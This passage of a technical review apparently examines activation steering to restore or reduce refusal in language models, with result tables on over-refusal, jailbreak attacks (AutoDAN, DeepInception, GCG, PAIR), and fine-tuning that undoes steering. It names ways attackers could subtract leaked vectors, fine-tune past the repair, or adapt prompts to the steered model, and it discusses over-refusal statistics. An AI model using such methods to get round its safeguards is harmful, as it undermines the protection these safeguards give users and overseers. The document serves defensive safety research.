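One reason this may fail in practice is that the official models refuse many of the alarming prompts. Harmful and "harmless" prompts then differ less in whether the model refuses them and more in topic and format, especially when the harmless set also contains exam questions. The experiment is too small to settle the matter, and both models were chosen because the first version had made them worse. Such cases tend to look better after almost any change. Repeating the swap on all 20 models would show whether Alpaca is generally the better choice. For now, operators should tune the harmless set, as they would the layer and the strength.

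### Finer features

Steering with something more specific than a difference in means might also reduce side effects. One option is to use a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. If one of those features represented only refusal, amplifying it should leave other abilities intact.

O'Brien and colleagues (2025), among others, have steered models with autoencoder features. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé collect discouraging evidence about this approach. In comparisons, it does worse than steering with ordinary vectors and can degrade a model's abilities, and the autoencoders often fail to find a sparse, interpretable feature for refusal. Goyal and Daumé left the approach out of their own experiments for these reasons.

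### Steering away from refusal

Steering can also reduce over-refusal. SCANS, the method of Cao and colleagues, subtracts a refusal vector when a request looks harmless and adds it when the request looks harmful. To classify a request, SCANS runs the model on the request followed by an agreeable opening such as "Sure". It subtracts the activation at the end of the opening from the activation at the end of the request, then measures the cosine similarity between this difference and the average difference for known harmful requests. If the similarity, averaged over several layers, is below a threshold, SCANS treats the request as harmless.

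Cao and colleagues tested this on two Llama-2 chat models and two versions of Vicuna, another family of open chat models. The refusal rates are for XSTest, a set of 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones.

| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 58.0% → 9.2% | 100% → 93.5% | 47.2% → 40.5% |
| Llama-2 13B | 34.4% → 7.2% | 99.5% → 97.5% | 53.6% → 53.0% |
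| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 88.0% → 87.0% | 49.9% → 46.8% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 98.0% → 93.5% | 55.8% → 55.0% |

The reduction in over-refusal is impressive, especially for Llama-2 7B, but that model also lost 6.7 points on MMLU, more than the 5% that Cao and colleagues give as the limit for the 7B models. SCANS steers every request in one direction or the other, including exam questions that don't need steering. Leaving clearly ordinary requests unsteered might prevent most of the accuracy loss.

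Refusal rates are sensitive to the threshold. At 0.75, the setting used for the table, Llama-2 7B refused 9.2% of the harmless prompts. At 0.70 it refused 33.2%. At 0.80 it refused only 3.6%, but refusals of harmful prompts fell to 71%. Cao and colleagues tested only released chat models. Fine-tuning could easily shift the similarities by 0.05, so anyone using SCANS on a fine-tuned model will probably need to retune the threshold.

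Goyal and Daumé looked for a side effect of steering that the usual tests miss. They used five methods to steer four chat models to refuse fewer harmless requests. They then measured the models' general ability, their safety on plain harmful requests, and their safety on the same requests preceded by a jailbreak. When computing the vectors, they included refusals of harmful requests in the behaviour to preserve. The table gives the results for the difference-in-means method. Safety is the share of replies that a judge model did not label harmful.

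| Model | Harmless requests answered | Safe, plain requests | Safe, with jailbreak | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% | 55% → 48% |
| Qwen 7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% | 62% → 59% |
| Llama 3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% | 49% → 50% |
| Gemma 2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% | 29% → 29% |

The steered models looked almost as safe as before on plain harmful requests, but with a jailbreak, all four became clearly less safe, and Llama 8B's safety halved. The other four methods also reduced every model's safety under jailbreaks, by 5 to 30 points.

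The first toy example suggests why. Plain harmful requests averaged 6.4 along the refusal direction, well above the boundary of 3.9. Suppose a jailbreak lowers them to 4.4, where the model still refuses them. A push of 1 away from refusal then takes the plain requests to 5.4 and the jailbroken ones to 3.4. The model still refuses the plain requests but now answers the jailbroken ones, so a test on plain requests can't reveal the lost margin.

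One of the five methods tries to avoid this by separating false refusal from true refusal. It computes a vector f from alarming harmless requests minus ordinary ones, and a vector t from harmful requests minus ordinary ones. With t̂ for t scaled to length 1, it removes from the model's activations the direction

f − (f·t̂) t̂

which is the part of f at right angles to t. This method preserved safety on plain requests about as well as any, but under jailbreaks it still cost Llama 8B 25 points.

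If a repair has caused over-refusal, subtracting the same vector is just equivalent to using a lower steering strength, and subtracting a different vector may undo part of the repair under conditions that the operator didn't test.

### One harmful request in a thousand

Unlike real traffic, benchmarks usually contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 1,000 is harmful. A million requests would then include 1,000 harmful ones and 999,000 harmless ones.

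Take Zhu and colleagues' figures for Llama-3 8B after fine-tuning on Alpaca. SafetyLock reduced the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 42.88% to 0.19%. It raised the share of ordinary prompts without a normal response from 0.6% to 1.9%. Applied to a million requests, this gives:

| | Without SafetyLock | With SafetyLock | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 429 | 2 | −427 |
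| Harmless requests not answered normally | 5,994 | 18,981 | +12,987 |

The repair prevents 427 harmful answers at the price of about 13,000 spoiled harmless ones, or 30 for each. If p is the share of harmful requests, the general formula is

harmless requests lost per harmful answer prevented = ((1 − p) / p) × (rise in harmless refusals / fall in harmful answers)

If one request in ten were harmful, the same repair would lose only 0.27 harmless requests per harmful answer prevented.

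The results on the 1B models make SafetyLock look worse. Suppose that 2% of harmless requests sound dangerous, which is about 20,000 in the million, and that a repair affects only those. Using the changes in safety and over-refusal from Han and Takahashi's comparison:

| Repair | Harmful answers prevented | Extra refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | 58 | 2,757 |
| RESTA | 59 | −320 |
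| Safety Direction Adapter | 85 | 420 |

SafetyLock now causes about 48 unwanted refusals for each harmful answer it prevents, the adapter causes about five, and RESTA causes none. These figures are subject to all the same uncertainty about strength and judges.

Whether 30 or 48 refusals are too many depends on what the model might otherwise say. They are easier to justify if they prevent instructions for a nerve agent than if they prevent unlicensed tax advice, but harmful-request benchmarks count the two equally. Gating would reduce unnecessary refusals, but when harmful requests are rare, most of the requests that trigger the gate can still be harmless. If 1,000 of a million requests are harmful, a gate that catches 95% of harmful requests and misclassifies 1% of harmless ones will open for 950 harmful requests and 9,990 harmless ones.

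Measuring rare refusals also requires a large test. If refusals of harmless requests rise by one percentage point, the model refuses about 10,000 more of every million such requests. With 500 prompts and a refusal rate near 2%, the standard error is 0.6 points, so a test of that size can barely detect such a rise. With 10,000 harmless prompts drawn from the customer's own traffic, the standard error falls to 0.14 points.

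## Who controls the steering and which attacks it withstands

Steering restores refusal only while the software that runs the model keeps adding the vector. It can therefore constrain people who send requests to the model, but not people who control that software or can run the model themselves.

### Who can switch it off

In testing SafetyLock, Zhu and colleagues assume an attacker who fine-tunes a safety-trained model to remove its refusals, typically through a provider's API. In that setting, the attacker is a customer who uploads training data and sees only the model's replies, while the provider trains and runs the model. Only the provider has the access to weights and activations that SafetyLock requires, so the customer can't remove the steering vector.

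The customer still chooses the training data. An attacker who suspects that the provider uses steering could test the steered model, change the data and fine-tune again, looking for damage that the vector doesn't repair. For example, the fine-tuning could stop the later layers from turning the refusal signal into a refusal. Zhu and colleagues trained on up to 10,000 harmful examples, but they took these from a public dataset and didn't choose them to defeat the steering.

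Steering can also work for a company that downloads a fine-tuned model, repairs it and serves it from its own machines. The company needs the fine-tuned weights, software that can change activations, and either the original model or vectors someone else has extracted from it. Its users can only send text. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker in this position, who can't see or change the vector but can send as many requests as the attack needs and learn from the replies. The repair protects only the company's own service, since anyone else can still download the unrepaired model. A company that rents a model through another company's API can steer it only if the provider offers steering as a feature.

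Steering can't constrain users who hold the weights, because they can run the model without the added vector or fine-tune it again. Writing the vector into the bias terms makes it slightly less obvious but no harder to remove. Other safeguards have much the same problem. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) note in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that a few steps of fine-tuning can remove refusal from a model whose weights are public. Steering is still useful to people who want their own copy to be safer, such as a school that runs a small model for its pupils.

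### Reversing the vector

Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that SafetyLock is a "symmetric locking mechanism", which someone with access to the weights or activations could work out and bypass. If the repair adds a vector s to an activation, subtracting s restores the original activation. Subtracting s could also weaken refusal in a model that never needed a repair.

Knowing the steering vector gives little advantage to an attacker who already holds the weights, because leaving the vector out is easier than subtracting it. A leaked vector matters more when the model is hosted. An outsider can't change activations with the vector alone, but can learn from it which direction a prompt would have to move the activations to avoid a refusal.

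Keeping the vectors secret may not help much either. If the original model is public, an attacker can compute similar vectors from it in a few minutes, as the provider did. Since one set of vectors may protect thousands of fine-tuned versions, a prompt that defeats the steering in one version might work in many others. A provider should therefore test the repair assuming that attackers roughly know the vectors.

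### Four prompt attacks

Zhu and colleagues also tested SafetyLock against jailbreaks, in a version of Llama-3 8B that fine-tuning had already made less safe. They used four attacks:

- AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreak prompts by varying them and keeping the ones that work best.
- DeepInception hides the request inside a story within a story.
- GCG searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply.
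- PAIR has a second language model rewrite the request in response to the target's replies.

The SafetyLock paper compares its method with six other defences that don't retrain the model, including paraphrasing the prompt, adding examples of refusals, reminding the model to behave responsibly, and rejecting prompts with high perplexity. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR).

| Attack | No defence | Best of the other six | SafetyLock |
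|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 84% | 32% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 98% | 96% | 2% |
| GCG | 74% | 0% | 10% |
| PAIR | 70% | 50% | 14% |

SafetyLock did far better than the other defences against three of the four attacks. The perplexity filter beat it on the fourth, GCG, whose strings usually look like gibberish, but had no effect on the other three. SafetyLock may have an advantage because its steering vector acts on every token of the reply, whatever the prompt contains, whereas a reminder or an example of a refusal only adds text to the prompt, which the jailbreak can outweigh.

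Every percentage in the comparison is even, which suggests that the test used only 50 requests per attack. If so, PAIR succeeded on seven of them, and its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 26%. The reductions are large enough that this uncertainty matters little, but the test can't rank the attacks that still succeed.

It would also help to know whether the steered model refuses harmless requests framed the same way as the attacks. A model that refuses every story within a story would score well against DeepInception but be less useful to novelists.

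### Did the attacks adapt to the steering?

Zhu and colleagues do not say whether they ran the attacks against the steered model or reused prompts that had worked without steering. Their results for other defences suggest they may have reused prompts. When the model examines its own output, all four success rates are identical to those without any defence, and with the perplexity filter, three of the four are. PAIR involves a good deal of chance, so a fresh run would be unlikely to succeed on exactly the same share of requests each time. However, a fixed random seed could produce the same pattern when a defence blocks nothing.

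The first toy example shows why it matters whether the attacker works against the steered model. The model refuses any request above 3.9 along the refusal direction. Suppose a harmful request starts at 4.9, and an attack rewrites it until the model complies at 3.5, then stops. If steering adds 1, the same prompt reaches 4.5 and the model refuses. The measured ASR falls, but an attacker working against the steered model would have kept rewriting the prompt. A prompt at 2.8, for example, would reach only 3.8 after steering, and the model would answer.

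A test with reused prompts therefore shows that steering defeats attacks prepared for a different target. This is useful against people who copy jailbreaks from the internet, but the test is much weaker evidence that steering would stop someone with an account with the provider and a week to work on an attack.

Xiong and colleagues use a better protocol. They fix the steering vector, treat the steered model as the target, and report results for plain harmful requests and for attacks that revise each request based on the steered model's reply. Their vectors were meant to make models more useful, either by reducing unnecessary refusals or by making them reply in JSON, a structured data format. Both kinds made the models easier to jailbreak, and attacks that revised their prompts weakened their safety further. They suggest that a small shift in the first few tokens towards answering can make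 such an attack much easier.

By the same reasoning, a small shift towards refusal might make the attack much harder, which would favour SafetyLock. Nobody has shown this for a repaired model. The closest evidence comes from SPECTRA and is mixed, because GCG still often succeeded against two of the five edited models.

Zhu and colleagues say that robustness to evolving attacks remains to be studied. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi and colleagues (2025) found that evaluations can easily make safeguards look more durable than they are, and they recommend limiting claims to a well-defined threat model. By that standard, we can claim only that SafetyLock blocks most of these four attacks when the attacker can't change the activations and may not have adapted the prompts to the steering.

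### Steering or retraining

Retraining can also restore refusal. Zhu and colleagues repaired a fine-tuned Llama-3 8B in two ways, each using 2,000 safety examples. Safety tuning trained the model to imitate safe answers, while preference training (DPO) trained it to prefer safe answers to the ones it had been giving, most of which were harmful.

| Repair | Time per fine-tuned model | Extra GPU memory | Harmfulness score |
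|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyLock | 0.01 seconds | 0 GB | 1.04 |
| Safety tuning | 779 seconds | 38.32 GB | 1.03 |
| Preference training | 7,622 seconds | 45.12 GB | 1.04 |

The three scores are practically the same, so the case for SafetyLock here depends on the time it saves. Preference training took just over two hours and safety tuning took 13 minutes. For a company with one model to repair, SafetyLock saves only 3 to 11 minutes over safety tuning once the one-off extraction of the vectors is included.

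For 10,000 fine-tuned versions, safety tuning would take about 90 days on the same hardware and preference training would take almost two and a half years, while SafetyLock would still need only one extraction.

Retraining is often the better choice for someone with only a few models and the hardware to train them. It can teach a model to tell harmful and harmless requests apart again, which adding a fixed steering vector can't do. It also suits a developer who plans to publish the weights, because it leaves no known vector for users to subtract, although they can still fine-tune the refusals away.

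The main risk of retraining on safety examples is that it changes the weights that hold the skill the customer trained into the model. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing some of the customer's own data into the safety examples, but a company that downloaded the model may not have that data. A company could also steer the model straight away and switch the steering off once a retrained version has passed its tests.

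### Fine-tuning the repaired model again

Customers often come back with more data. A provider that adds the vector only at inference can fine-tune the unsteered weights and then reattach the vector. It should probably keep steering off during training. A vector that pushes the model towards refusing harmless requests would make it do worse on the training examples, so training would favour any weight change that cancelled the push.

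A repair written into the weights has to survive the new training. The best evidence comes from Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, but the two edits they studied had different aims, removing refusal and shortening answers. They applied each edit to five chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then trained all the weights further, either on example answers or by reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the replies. The table gives averages over the five models.

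| Stage | Harmful requests refused | Length of short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 90% | 107.8 tokens |
| After the edit | 6% | 60.7 tokens |
| Edit, then training on example answers | 61% | 68.6 tokens |
| Edit, then reinforcement learning | 7% | 59.4 tokens |

Training on example answers undid 69% of the effect of removing refusal, while reinforcement learning undid only 2%. The two kinds of training used different data, so the gap doesn't show that reinforcement learning itself undoes less of the effect. About 0.1% of the example answers were refusals, yet they seem to have been enough to bring back much of the old behaviour. Results also varied a lot between models, with Llama-3 8B recovering a little under half of its lost refusals and SOLAR 10.7B recovering all of them.

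Further training reversed at most 0.79% of any edit, even in models whose behaviour had returned to normal. The training had evidently given these models another way to refuse. Checking that a repair is still in the weights therefore doesn't show that it still works.

These results are only indirect evidence about restored refusal. Glass and colleagues removed a behaviour that the models had learned thoroughly, which may be why it came back easily. A repair tries to bring that behaviour back, so the original safety training might help the repair last. But ordinary instruction data, which weakened refusal in the first place, consists almost entirely of compliant answers. If 0.1% of the examples can undo an edit, data that rewards compliance throughout could plausibly undo a repair. One could settle this by restoring refusal with a weight edit, fine-tuning the model on Alpaca, and counting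 the refusals again.

Glass and colleagues recommend testing the model's behaviour after any further training. They also prefer steering during inference where the software allows it, because the operator can recompute the vector after that training. To restore refusal, though, the operator should keep the vector computed from the original model and retune only its strength, because the fine-tuned model may have lost the refusal signal.

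### Several vectors at once

An operator may also want to add vectors for other purposes, such as changing the model's tone. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering for traits with no obvious link to refusal raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. In five of their six models, the effect depended closely on how much the vector overlapped with the refusal direction, and vectors that pointed away from refusal made the model less safe.

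In a repaired model, such a vector would cancel part of the repair. If the repair adds 1 along the refusal direction and a friendliness vector subtracts 0.6, only 0.4 remains. Removing the overlapping part from the friendliness vector may not be enough to prevent this. In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026) tested this approach on Qwen2.5 14B, where steering for other traits had raised the average attack success rate from 9.0% to 26.8%. Removing the refusal direction from the steering vectors reduced the rate only to 18.8%.

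They reduced it to 7.5% by removing a different direction, trained to protect refusal while preserving the intended trait and avoiding extra refusals of harmless requests. Their tests included the GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR attacks, none of which they had used in training. The method uses the unsteered model's refusals as its target, so if a fine-tuned model no longer refuses, the operator would have to switch on the repair first and use the repaired model as the target.
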